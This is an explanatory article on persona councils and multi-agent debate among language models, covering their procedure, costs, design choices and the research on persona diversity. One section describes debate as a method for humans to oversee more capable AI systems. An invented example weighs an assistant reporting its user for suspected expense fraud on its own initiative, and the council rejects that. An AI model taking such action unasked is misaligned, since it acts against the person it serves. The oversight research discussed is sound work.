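# Persona councils: debate among role-played language model personas, and when their agreement means something

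## What a persona council is and where the idea came from

A persona council is a way of using a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to answer a question. The model plays several characters who argue with each other, and only the positions that withstand the others' objections go into the answer. The characters may run on one model or several. People also call this an "AI council" or "LLM council", and researchers who study the arguing mostly call it "multi-agent debate", where an agent is one running copy of a model with its own instructions.

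The method has four parts. A persona is a character, role or stance assigned to the model by an instruction placed before the question. In the debate, the personas criticise one another. A survival rule then determines which positions remain after all the objections, and the write-up turns those positions into a usable text.

Everyday councils often lack one of these. Toback's *Using an AI "Council" to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision-Making*, a guide on a Duke University website, offers a ready-made prompt with an Analyst, a Skeptic, an Evidence Checker, a Student/User Advocate, an Implementation Lead and a Final Synthesizer. ChatGPT wrote most of the guide, so it is evidence of what people do with councils, not of what works. It sensibly recommends that each role raise at least two objections before any synthesis. But the prompt has no rule for when an objection defeats a recommendation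 and when it is only mentioned, so the Synthesizer decides.

### What a persona changes in the model

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. The text supplied at the start is called the prompt. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and they don't change when the model answers a question.

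A persona instruction is simply more prompt. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) each persona is one sentence, "You are" followed by a description, and the fifty descriptions include a Roman imperial jurist who sticks to precedent and a radical anarchist who distrusts every imposed structure. The personas in *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) are closer to working habits: a "Rigorous Formalist" has to define all variables at the start and justify each step. Either way the model now continues from a different text, so different continuations become likely. In symbols, persona *k* answers question *x* with a draw from

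P(answer | p_k, x; θ)

where p_k is the persona's text and θ stands for the weights. Only p_k changes from one persona to the next. The jurist has read no law that the anarchist has not. All personas of one model therefore start from a shared prior, meaning the tendencies towards certain answers that they inherit from its training.

The instruction can still affect which part of that learning the model uses. In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose its own experts for a task and play all of them within a single prompt. One task was to write a story that included the answers to ten trivia questions. GPT-4 got 77.0% of the answers right with an ordinary prompt and 84.7% with the cast of experts. The model had been given no new knowledge, but writing in the voice of a pop singer's fan presumably made it more likely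 to produce the right song title. The weaker GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did not show the benefit.

Chance is the other source of variety. The program that picks the tokens usually draws them at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and one different word early on can change the rest of the reasoning. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, the probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(z_i / T), so a low temperature T favours the top-scoring token, and a temperature of zero means always taking it. Two council members may therefore answer differently because of their personas or because of chance, and experiments do not always separate the two causes.

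### The simplest rival: a majority vote over samples

Chance alone already yields a cheap method for improving answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, asked one model the same question many times, let it reason its way to an answer each time, threw the reasoning away and took the commonest final answer:

â = argmax_a Σ_i 1[a_i = a]

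The sum counts how many of the sampled answers a_i equal *a*. The method uses no personas or conversation. With 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual explanation of why majority voting works. If each sample is right with probability above one half, and the samples are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as samples are added. At 60% per sample, three votes are right about 65% of the time and 41 votes about 90%. Even 30% can be enough if the wrong answers are spread over many values, because the right answer can still get the most votes. But the probability of a right answer varies from question to question, and when the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely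 to win.

The vote also needs countable answers, so Wang and colleagues restricted it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers. It can't be applied to forty essays on whether a university should adopt a policy, because no two will be alike. Open-ended questions like this one are therefore the natural use for a council. Where answers are short and countable, a council has to beat the vote to justify its cost.

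### Debate for oversight

Research on debate began with a different problem, which was how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) identify this as the older of two lines of work called "debate".

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, is where the idea began. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most useful true information. One agent wins and the other loses. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to assess the final point in dispute, and does not need to know everything about either place. An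 agent that abandons its argument partway through and proposes Hawaii instead loses the debate.

All this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question and supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If the judge is a fast but limited algorithm that can only check one proposed answer, it can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge referees a perfectly played debate, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in any game of limited length. In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six pixels, having two agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from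 59.4% to 88.9%. They also acknowledged that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

Debate in this sense is a training method. Agents argue against each other, training adjusts their weights based on the judge's verdicts, and afterwards an agent can answer without debating. In an ordinary persona council, the debate happens while the model is in use and the weights don't change, so success with one method is weak evidence for the other. Research on debate for oversight is still active. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that the best way of pooling human judges' decisions, a weighted vote, raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no pooling method significantly helped groups of weaker AI judges.

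### Debate for better answers

Persona councils mostly descend from the second line of work, which began in 2023 and has no ignorant judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) gave three copies of GPT-3.5 the same question. Each copy answered alone, read the other answers and wrote a revised one. The copies had no opposing interests, were given identical prompts in the main experiments, and nearly always ended up agreeing.

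Liang, He and colleagues (2023) observed in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that a model asked to reconsider its own answer tends to restate it, which they called "Degeneration-of-Thought". So they told one debater to argue the affirmative side and the other to disagree, and used a third model call to judge when the debate had produced a solution. In one of their puzzles, a small circle rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The model on its own answered that the small circle turns three times. The debater told to disagree pointed out that the trip around adds a turn, which makes four.

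*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced personas in the full sense. A panel of referees, each with a different role description, decided which of two chatbot replies was better. The final decision was a majority vote or an average, and the referees were not asked to agree.

| Study and task | Questions | One answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, arithmetic | 100 | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
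| Du and colleagues, grade-school maths | 100 | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, trick arithmetic | 200 | 26.0% | 29.5% | 37.0% |
| Chan and colleagues, judging replies (GPT-3.5) | 80 | 53.8% | not tested | 60.0% |

Research on multi-agent debate grew quickly after these results. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) found 14 qualifying papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, though its search ended in July 2025. It also found no settled definition of debate. Du and colleagues wanted the models to reach a common answer, Chan and colleagues did not require one, and Liang and colleagues left the decision to a judge.

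The 2023 results are weak evidence about councils today, partly because the models are long out of date. The arithmetic gain in the first row is large, but the gain over the vote on grade-school problems is four in a hundred, well within the margin of error, and the debate used at least six model answers per problem while the vote used three. Liang and colleagues chose questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong. An order to disagree helps on such questions, but it might do harm where the obvious answer is usually right.

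There is even less evidence for personas in particular. Du and colleagues tried them once, telling copies of the model to be a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on a hundred exam questions rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They ran no majority vote on that test, although the questions were multiple-choice and a vote would have been easy. Chan and colleagues found that referees with different roles scored 60.0%, while referees with identical role descriptions scored 53.8%, no better than a single referee. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review, reports this as showing that diversity of roles is "critical", but the gap is only five verdicts out of 80. Chan and colleagues had also set the temperature to zero, so referees with the same instructions had almost no source of variation. The comparison shows that some variety is better than almost none, but it doesn't test whether personas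 are a better source of variety than random sampling.

Du and colleagues also noticed that their copies tended to agree with one another and would confidently affirm a shared answer that was wrong. Two years later, Wynn and colleagues tested ten groupings of three small models on common-sense questions. In all ten, the vote after the debate was less accurate than a vote on the opening answers.

### What people use councils for

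None of this has slowed adoption. Persona councils are usually demonstrated on hard decisions. Toback's examples include setting a course policy on AI and interpreting a student survey, *Consistent but Biased* (2026) deals with clinical decisions, and in *Can AI agents make law* (2026) personas debate and draft constitutions. Reviewing documents and code is probably a more natural use, since the objecting roles are good at finding faults. *The Star Chamber*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a panel of models that reviews code and replaces the chore of pasting one chatbot's answer into another.

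Chan and colleagues built their panel to judge the output of other models, and this remains a common use of persona councils. Some developers also train models on the result. Du and colleagues had already suggested training the original model on the debated answers, so that it would give the better answer without the debate.

Some of the best-known councils don't use personas. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released his LLM Council in November 2025. In his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), models from several companies answer the same question and review and rank one another's work, then a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response. According to VentureBeat, the models see each other's answers without names. The Council feature in Microsoft's Researcher tool puts several models' reports side by side, with a cover letter on where they agree and disagree. Both designs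 get their variety from differences in the models' training, whereas a council of personas on one model has to get it from a few sentences of prompt.

A numerical example shows how much that matters. Suppose three members each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and all three say yes. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, so the answer has a 93% chance of being right. If the second and third members only restate what the first would have said, the chance is still 70%. The transcript could be identical in both cases, with three characters giving their own reasons for the same verdict. So when does agreement among personas add evidence rather than repeat one opinion?

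## How a council runs, step by step

Whether agreement among personas adds evidence depends first on what each persona read before it answered, which the council's procedure determines. A full council has six steps, though in practice many skip some.

A council is a program that calls a model several times, each time sending it text and getting text back. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a persona can build on its earlier answer only if the program sends that answer again. In the pseudocode, Q is the question, P is the list of persona instructions, and each `ask` is a call in which the model receives only what is in the brackets.

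```
A = [ask(p, Q)         for p in P]       # blind first round
C = [ask(p, Q, A)      for p in P]       # cross-examination
R = [ask(p, Q, A, C)   for p in P]       # revision
result = ask(chair, Q, A, C, R, rule)    # survival rule and write-up
```

1. Choose the personas. A person writes the instructions, or a model proposes them after reading the question. No member has answered anything yet.
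2. Run a blind first round. Each member sees its own instruction and the question, and nothing from the others. It returns a position with reasons.
3. Cross-examine. Each member sees all the opening answers and returns attacks on them. An attack is an argument that gives anyone who accepts it a reason to reject another argument. "This would break the law" can be an attack, while "I would stress a different point" is only a comment.
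4. Revise. Each member sees the opening answers and all the attacks. It replies to the attacks on its own position, then keeps, changes or withdraws that position.
5. Apply the survival rule. The members see nothing new. A rule, ideally one that the designer fixed in advance, determines which positions still stand after every attack. A very simple rule is that a position falls if its holder left any attack on it unanswered.
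6. Write up the result. The chair, which can be another model call, a program or a person, sees the whole record and turns the surviving positions into one text, the synthesis.

The second step is the only one in which members answer without influencing each other. If four personas agree at that point, the main worry is that they share a prior. If they agree only after the fourth step, some may also have copied others, so the opening answers are worth keeping even when the chair no longer needs them.

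Councils that run inside a single prompt have no blind round. In Toback's prompt, the Analyst gives an initial recommendation, and the Skeptic, the Evidence Checker and the rest follow in the same reply. Every later role therefore starts from the Analyst's answer, even though the guide lists less anchoring on the first answer as a benefit of councils.

### An example: suspected expense fraud

Suppose an employee uses an AI assistant at work to sort her receipts, and it finds that she seems to have claimed the same hotel bill twice. A council of four personas debates whether the assistant should report her to the company. The instructions and replies in this example are invented, and real ones would be longer.

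| Persona | Instruction | Opening answer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | You are an internal auditor. Judge proposals by whether they catch and prove losses. | Report it. Two claims for one bill are good evidence, and it is the company's money. |
| Privacy lawyer | You are a privacy lawyer. Judge proposals by what the company has told staff about monitoring. | Don't report it, unless company policy says that the assistant may. |
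| Employee advocate | You represent staff in disciplinary cases. Judge proposals by what they do to an innocent person. | Don't report it. Ask her first, because she may have an explanation. |
| Sceptic | Find the weakest assumption in any proposal, including a popular one. | Unclear. It depends on how often the assistant is wrong, and nobody knows. |

In the cross-examination, the sceptic objects that the auditor's position would lead to too many false accusations. Suppose 2% of expense claims are fraudulent, and the assistant flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 18 fraudulent and 49 honest ones, so almost three in four reports would accuse an innocent person. The auditor objects to the advocate's position because asking employees first gives guilty ones time to destroy evidence. The advocate objects to the lawyer's condition because nobody would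 see a one-sentence warning on page 40 of a policy.

Then they revise their positions. The auditor gives up automatic reporting but proposes an exception for large sums. The advocate replies that both claims are already in the company's expense system, where the employee can't delete them, and keeps the original position. The lawyer accepts the point about page 40 and requires a notice on the assistant's screen. The sceptic now supports asking first.

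Under the simple rule, "ask her first" survives because the advocate answered the one attack on it. The lawyer's amended condition also survives, but automatic reporting does not. The exception for large sums survives too, but it was never tested, because the auditor first raised it in the last round, when it was too late for anyone to attack it. A careful chair would therefore write that the assistant should raise the double claim with the employee and should not report her on its own initiative, that the company may turn reporting on if an on-screen notice tells staff about it, and that the council has not examined an exception for large sums.

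The chair should also mention that the sceptic made up the 2%, the 90% and the 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but no persona questioned these numbers, and they were the main thing that weakened the auditor's case. One ordinary call to the model might well have produced the same recommendation, but the record of the debate lets a reader find the argument that led the council to drop automatic reporting and check it against the company's real figures.

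### Counting the calls and the reading

The four personas each wrote once in each of three rounds, and the chair wrote once, for a total of 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 calls. A council with *n* personas and *r* rounds takes *nr* + 1 calls, so an extra persona adds *r* calls and an extra round adds *n*.

The amount of text to read grows faster, because a new member has to read everyone else and everyone else has to read the new member. Say the question and the instructions take 200 tokens per call and each reply takes 300. In the first round nobody reads any replies. In the second, four members read four replies each, and in the third they read eight each. The chair then reads all twelve. That is 16 + 32 + 12 = 60 readings of a reply. In general the number is

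n² · r(r − 1)/2 + nr

Adding the question and instructions for all 13 calls gives 20,600 tokens of reading.

| Council | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 4 personas, 3 rounds | 13 | 20,600 |
| 8 personas, 3 rounds | 25 | 69,800 |
| 4 personas, 6 rounds | 25 | 84,200 |

The larger councils make about twice as many calls as the first, and read 3.4 and 4.1 times as much.

A program can save a lot of this by sending only the latest round. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, define the usual protocol that way:

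y_{i,t} = π_i(x; Y_{i,t−1}, y_{i,t−1})

Here member *i* answers in round *t* from the question *x*, the other members' answers in the previous round (Y) and, optionally, its own previous answer (y). If the chair also reads only the final answers, a council of four personas reads about 30,000 tokens over six rounds instead of 84,200. But an objection from round two is then lost unless a member repeats it, and the chair can't check whether anyone answered it. Summaries also reduce the reading, but they too can omit an important point.

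### The design choices

The survey by Motger and colleagues groups these choices by whether they concern the participants, how they interact, or how they reach agreement. It classifies 151 designs from 141 papers. The shares do not always add up to 100%, because some designs compare several options and are counted more than once, while others leave an option unspecified.

| Choice | Commonest option | Main alternative |
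|---|---|---|
| Personas | distinct, 53.6% | one persona for all members, 44.4% |
| Underlying model | the same for all members, 81.5% | several models, 27.8% |
| Who reads whom | everyone reads everyone, 72.2% | a fixed partial network, 23.2% |
| Order of speaking | simultaneous, 47.0% | sequential, 42.4% |
| What members receive | the full text, 86.1% | a summary, 10.6% |
| Who decides | the members together, 52.3% | a judge, 39.1% |

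The first row matters most for persona councils. In 44.4% of the designs, all members have the same persona, so if they also run on the same model, their opening answers differ almost entirely by chance. The 53.6% figure for differing personas is generous, because a separate count in the same survey found that only 46.4% of the designs set up an explicit persona at all. The larger figure must include smaller differences, perhaps the two sides of a debate. A good deal of the research on "debate" is therefore not about personas.

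According to Motger and colleagues, designers let every member read what every other member writes by convention, although the few studies that tried sparser networks found similar or better results with less computation. In one such network, a ring, each member reads only what its neighbours write. In another, members are split into groups that debate separately and exchange summaries.

Speaking order matters more. In a simultaneous round all members write from the same text, while in a sequential round each member also sees what earlier speakers wrote. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic persona. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order had a statistically significant effect on the personas' expressed attitudes. All three leaned further right in the early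 rounds when the Republican opened, and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks the attitudes tended to be the same whether the first speaker had been neutral or partisan, but a council that stops earlier may still show the effect of who spoke first.

*When Order Matters* (2026) points out that a different speaking order changes what the later members write, because they reason from different text. Shuffling finished answers would not reproduce this effect. The study runs each debate in mirrored orders, with the same models and questions. Anyone with a sequential council can do the same to see whether the verdict changes. Having members answer simultaneously in the first round avoids the problem in that round.

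The next choice is whether members know who wrote each answer. Choi and colleagues had copies of one model debate, with each copy seeing one other copy's answer. For cases where the two disagreed, the researchers subtracted how often a copy kept its own answer from how often it switched to the other's. The difference should have been near zero, because the copies were identical and neither answer deserved more trust on average. For one Qwen model on a multiple-choice exam, it was 0.608, so the model strongly favoured the other copy's answer. It fell to 0.024 when the researchers removed the labels that marked an answer as the model's own or a peer's.

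Hiding names is simple when the members are different models without personas. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a council of three models that grades students' oral exams. Each grader sees the others only as "Peer 1" and "Peer 2". Hiding names works less well in a persona council, because the content of an answer can reveal which persona gave it. An answer about what a notice to staff must say obviously comes from the privacy lawyer, even if it is labelled only with a letter.

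It is unclear whether more rounds of debate are worth the extra computation. Oriol, Motger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o sort 621 software requirements into those that describe what a program does and those that describe qualities such as speed. A single classifier was right on 72.6%. With one debater arguing for each category and a judge choosing between them, accuracy rose to 81.6%, although the debaters never read each other's arguments. Adding one exchange of rebuttals raised it to 82.5%, which is five more requirements. The reported token count exactly doubled, from about 1.5 million to 3.0 million, even though the judge had a longer transcript to read, so the second figure looks calculated rather than measured and probably understates the number of tokens used.

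Those debaters also could not concede, because their instructions fixed the side each one argued. A debater's final position therefore carried no information about which side was right, and the outcome depended on the judge. The exam graders in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* could change their scores. One lowered a mark to 3 after a peer pointed out that the student had never worked through the project's second-order effects. The grader justified the change by citing the transcript, not the peer's score. A council that allows concessions should ask members to justify them this way, because a member that only writes "I now agree" may have yielded to an argument or to the majority.

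Agreement is the least developed part of the taxonomy. Only 97 of the 151 designs have a formal procedure for settling the result. Of these, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% debate until everyone agrees, and 13.4% have a judge weigh the arguments. The taxonomy has no separate category for rules that check each position against the attacks on it, as in the fifth step.

### Karpathy's council and its persona versions

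In Karpathy's LLM Council, several models first answer the question. The program labels the answers "Response A", "Response B" and so on, and sends the full set to every model for comments and a ranking. Each model therefore also ranks its own answer, without being told which one it is. A chairman then receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the final response. The council has no revision step and no survival rule. With four models, the process takes nine calls.

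The models don't reply to criticism in this design, so a wrong objection stands unless the chairman notices the mistake. The program hides the models' names from the rankers but gives them to the chairman, so the chairman could favour a famous model. It also calculates each model's average rank, which it shows to the user but not to the chairman. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) adapted Karpathy's code for eye-disease cases, with four models per council, and gave the chairman anonymous answers.

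Other people replaced the different models with personas. In *How to finally trust Claude’s advice (using Karpathy’s LLM Council method)*, X user itsolelehmann runs five advisors inside Claude: a Contrarian who looks for a fatal flaw, a First Principles Thinker, an Expansionist who looks for missed opportunities, an Outsider with no background knowledge, and an Executor who focuses on practical next steps. The program labels the answers with shuffled letters. Five reviewers then pick the strongest answer, name the one with the biggest blind spot, and add anything that all five advisors missed. Asking what the advisors missed is a good addition because a ranking can only compare points already made.

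The author promises "5 independent perspectives", but the article's own example gives reason to doubt their independence. The author asked whether to sell a recorded course or a live workshop, and the points from all five advisors favoured the workshop. Even the Contrarian attacked only the course. Claude played all five personas, so their agreement could be one opinion expressed in five styles. The author ran the workshop, 180 people signed up, and they rated it 4.8 out of 5. It may have been the right choice, but nobody knows how the course would have sold.

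### A council that reviews grant proposals

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It uses Karpathy's code as a reference for a council of five personas: a Cost Analyst, an Ethics Assessor, a Tech Evangelist, a Methodological Sceptic and an Impact Champion. Each must review the whole proposal but focuses on its own subject. The Sceptic, for instance, focuses on controls, validation and error analysis.

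The council makes eleven model calls over three stages. In the first stage, each persona reads the full proposal and returns a review consisting of a score from 1 to 6 and a justification. In the second, each persona sees the reviews without the reviewers' names, along with a summary of the proposal, then comments on each review and ranks them. In the third, the chair receives the reviews, the rankings and the combined ranking, and writes one final review with one score.

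Thorne and colleagues damaged six real proposals to the EPSRC, a British public funder of engineering and physical sciences, in 42 ways. They inflated budgets, removed key staff, set impossible timetables and deleted explanations of acronyms. Three other models judged whether each review identified the damage, giving one point for a clear identification and half a point for a vague one. The study compared the council with a single reviewer that read the whole proposal at once and another that read it section by section.

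| Reviewer | Average detection score | Reliability of scores | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proposal | 0.17 | 0.14 | 21 million |
| Section by section | 0.29 | 0.50 | 27 million |
| Council of five personas | 0.17 | 0.11 | 153 million |

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals rather than noise between repeated reviews of the same proposal. The token counts are for the model's lowest reasoning setting. The council read about seven times as much as the single reviewer but found no more of the damage. That ratio would have been higher if the rankers had read the full proposals.

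The most likely explanation is that the personas did not address the model's main difficulty, the length of the prompt. The prompt for reviewing a whole proposal also included the review guidelines and the funding call, so it often exceeded 30,000 tokens, and models reason less well over texts that long. Dividing the proposal into sections made the task easier, whereas the council gave the same long text to five personas that all had the same trouble with it. The council clearly identified the problem in 12 of 510 reviews of proposals with damaged clarity.

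The chair may have made things worse. Thorne and colleagues designed it to give less weight to unusual comments that the members had ranked low, which could include a planted flaw that only the Cost Analyst spotted. The chair's instructions did mention valid minority concerns, but that may not have been enough. Thorne and colleagues split the reviews of two proposals into separate claims, and 22.2% of the council's claims were negative, compared with 41.7% of the single reviewer's. Criticism may have been lost between the five original reviews and the final text, but this is a guess without a count of the claims in those original reviews.

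The experiment used one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and six computer science proposals from one university, so a stronger model might still make better use of the personas. Thorne and colleagues also didn't test a council that read section by section, or five reviewers with identical instructions. Those two comparisons would separate the effect of the personas from the effect of the long text.

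## Writing the personas and checking that they disagree

The five personas that reviewed grant proposals differed mainly in which part of a proposal they focused on. Personas can also differ in other ways, some of which change the model's answers much more than others.

### What a persona can specify

A persona instruction can specify expertise, values, a method of reasoning or a fixed stance. Many combine several of these.

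| What it specifies | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | a front-line intensive care nurse | adds no knowledge that the model lacks |
| Values | someone who wants strict price controls on medicines | can become a caricature |
| Method of reasoning | a pathologist who works backward from the failure | may not suit the question |
| Fixed stance | a sceptic who always opposes the majority | its conclusion is no evidence |

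An expertise label can only draw out what the model already knows, so a designer who wants more knowledge in the council has to supply documents. In *Can AI agents make law*, Ricaud and Galushko let one persona search four texts on digital rights.

Values have a clearer effect. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave four models 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The personas judged 131 quarrels from a Reddit forum on a scale from 1 (the writer is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Ideology and personality moved the scores most, and social class had no statistically significant effect. So a designer who wants disagreement should describe what a persona believes, and can usually leave out its social class.

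Even ideology had a limited effect. The researchers had picked quarrels that split human raters evenly, with an average score of 3. In three of the four models, every group of personas averaged below 3, as did the model without a persona. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the writer most and libertarian-left ones least, but both groups leaned the same way. Individual personas disagreed about particular quarrels, so they had something to debate, but the model's shared prior still shifted all their judgments in the same direction.

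*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) uses a much fuller template than the usual sentence or two. Each persona has a core principle, the theories behind it, typical questions, criteria for deciding, a debating style, references, and "forbidden moves", which are arguments it should avoid. The criteria and forbidden moves are probably the most useful parts, because they give the persona a reason to reject a proposal, which a job title alone does not.

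Giving personas fixed stances guarantees that somebody argues each side. However, the chair then learns nothing from a persona's final position, as with the debaters who sorted software requirements.

### Choosing a set for spread

Four good descriptions can still make a poor council if two of them are almost the same. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng measure this with a determinant. They feed each persona's sentence to the model that will play it, average the model's internal numbers over the tokens, and scale the result to length 1. Each persona then corresponds to an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarities of all pairs form a matrix S, and the team's score is

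D = det(S)

With two personas whose similarity is *c*, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and *c* in the other two places, so

D = 1 − c²

Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 have a D of about 0.10, while two personas with a similarity of 0.5 have a D of 0.75. Geometrically, D is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two arrows span, or the squared volume that they span if there are three.

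The determinant is useful because a single redundant pair brings it close to zero. Suppose the first two personas in a trio have a similarity of 0.99 and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average similarity is a moderate 0.46, but D is only 0.02. A trio in which all three similarities equal that average scores 0.55. A designer who looked only at the average would not notice that two personas in the first trio are nearly identical.

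Ferreira, Liu and Zheng wrote 50 deliberately extreme personas and scored all 19,600 possible trios for distinctness, separately for each model. Scoring a trio by its closest pair instead gave a similar ranking, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.92. But when they took the vectors from a separate model built to compare the meanings of sentences, the median correlation was only 0.29, so which personas count as distinct depends a lot on the model used to measure them. All of these scores compare the personas' descriptions, before any persona has answered a question.

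Personas chosen from a list can also be only as varied as the list. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by evolving new personas. Its program picks as parents the personas that are far from their nearest neighbour or in a thinly populated region. A language model then rewrites the parents, guided by written feedback on how to make them more unusual. The program adds valid offspring to the pool if they are isolated enough, and discards near-duplicates. After many rounds, an algorithm picks the five personas whose closest pair is as far apart as possible.

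Moon and colleagues also picked a set to represent the original pool as well as possible. On their scale, the closest pair in that set was 10.5 apart, compared with 13.7 for a random set and 24.4 for the evolved set. So a council meant to represent the public needs different personas from one meant to find unusual ideas.

They tested the personas, played by Gemma 4 31B, on creative tasks such as listing unusual uses for a tin can. Originality in the table is the average distance from a list of common uses, and another model rated usefulness.

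| Prompt | Originality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 10.79 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 11.89 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas | 13.61 | 4.08 |
| Prompt tuned for creativity, no personas | 17.15 | about 3.4 |
| Same prompt with evolved personas | 17.65 | 3.38 |

The evolved personas also made the answers 78.8% more varied than the task prompt did, even though they were not tuned to the task. But a well-written request for creativity increased originality more than the evolved personas did, though it also reduced usefulness more. Adding the personas to that request helped a little more.

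The spread in the personas' descriptions was only loosely related to the spread in their answers. Across 14 sets of personas, the correlation was 0.40 on the unusual-uses task (90% interval −0.19 to 0.78) and 0.55 on a collection of open-ended chat questions (0.12 to 0.81). Direct swaps gave better evidence of a link. In all six cases where Moon and colleagues replaced a representative set with a spread-out one from the same pool, the answers became more varied on both tasks.

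### The persona ladder

An unusual answer is almost by definition a success when the task is to think of creative uses for a tin can, but it is usually wrong when the task is arithmetic. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested spread on questions with right answers, using 23 small open models with between 0.6 and 109 billion weights. For each model, they assembled 11 trios of personas, ranging from the lowest determinant to the highest. Every trio debated each question for three rounds and then voted. They compared these debates with one among three copies of the same model without personas.

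| Task | No personas | Near-identical trio | Most distinct trio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 91.2% | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| Academic exam questions | 76.5% | −4.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Common-sense questions | 78.3% | −7.3 points | −4.4 points |

Giving the models personas lowered average accuracy on all three tasks, and accuracy fell most when the personas were nearly identical. More distinct personas recovered part of the loss, most clearly on the exam questions, where accuracy rose 2.9 points from the bottom of the ladder to the top. But more distinct personas did not disagree more in the blind first round. The correlation between a trio's place on the ladder and its first-round disagreement, computed within each model and task, averaged −0.01.

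Ferreira, Liu and Zheng call the loss a "persona tax". They think playing any character takes up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. This fits their finding that the tax was smaller for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.46. The length of the persona descriptions can't explain much, because they all had between 11 and 19 words and length accounted for less than 9% of the differences between personas.

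The paper's explanation for the partial recovery is less convincing. It suggests that near-identical personas push all three members towards the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct, while distinct personas make different ones. If so, the distinct trios should have disagreed more in the first round, but they didn't. The personas at the bottom of the ladder may instead have been bad ones. The paper describes these trios as "near-clone single-metric evaluators", meaning characters who judge everything by one measure, and the amount by which individual personas lowered performance varied by as much as 21 points. A trio of near-identical but sensible personas might do much better.

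The results are also weak evidence about ordinary professional roles, because the 50 characters include some who unsurprisingly do poorly on exams, such as a baby who can't yet speak and a Zen master who communicates only in riddles. The effect varied greatly between models. The most distinct trio cut Ministral 3 8B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 72% to 39%, while Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, rose from 84% to 87% on the exam questions. Each task had 100 questions, so Llama's three-point gain may be due to chance, unlike Ministral's 33-point loss.

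The two kinds of debate also differed in temperature. The personas ran at 1.0, and the copies without personas ran at temperatures spread between 0.5 and 1.0. When the researchers tested this spread without any debate, they found an average effect of at most 0.4 points, far too small to account for the losses.

### Personas drawn from real opinions

A very different way to write personas is to start from what people have said. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) used surveys from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. Participants had rated statements about the issue before the discussion. For each of three topics (energy, a bridge in Fremantle and Swiss healthcare), an algorithm sorted the participants into five clusters of people with similar ratings.

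A language model then wrote a value profile for each cluster, based on the five statements where it differed most from the average. Each profile had six to eight sentences of opinions and reasons, with no age, job or other personal details. A second model read only the profile and tried to identify the five statements. Flechtner accepted a profile if the second model found at least three of them and had the direction right on at least three. All 15 profiles eventually passed, but they took about six attempts each, which is a good reason not to trust the first draft of a persona.

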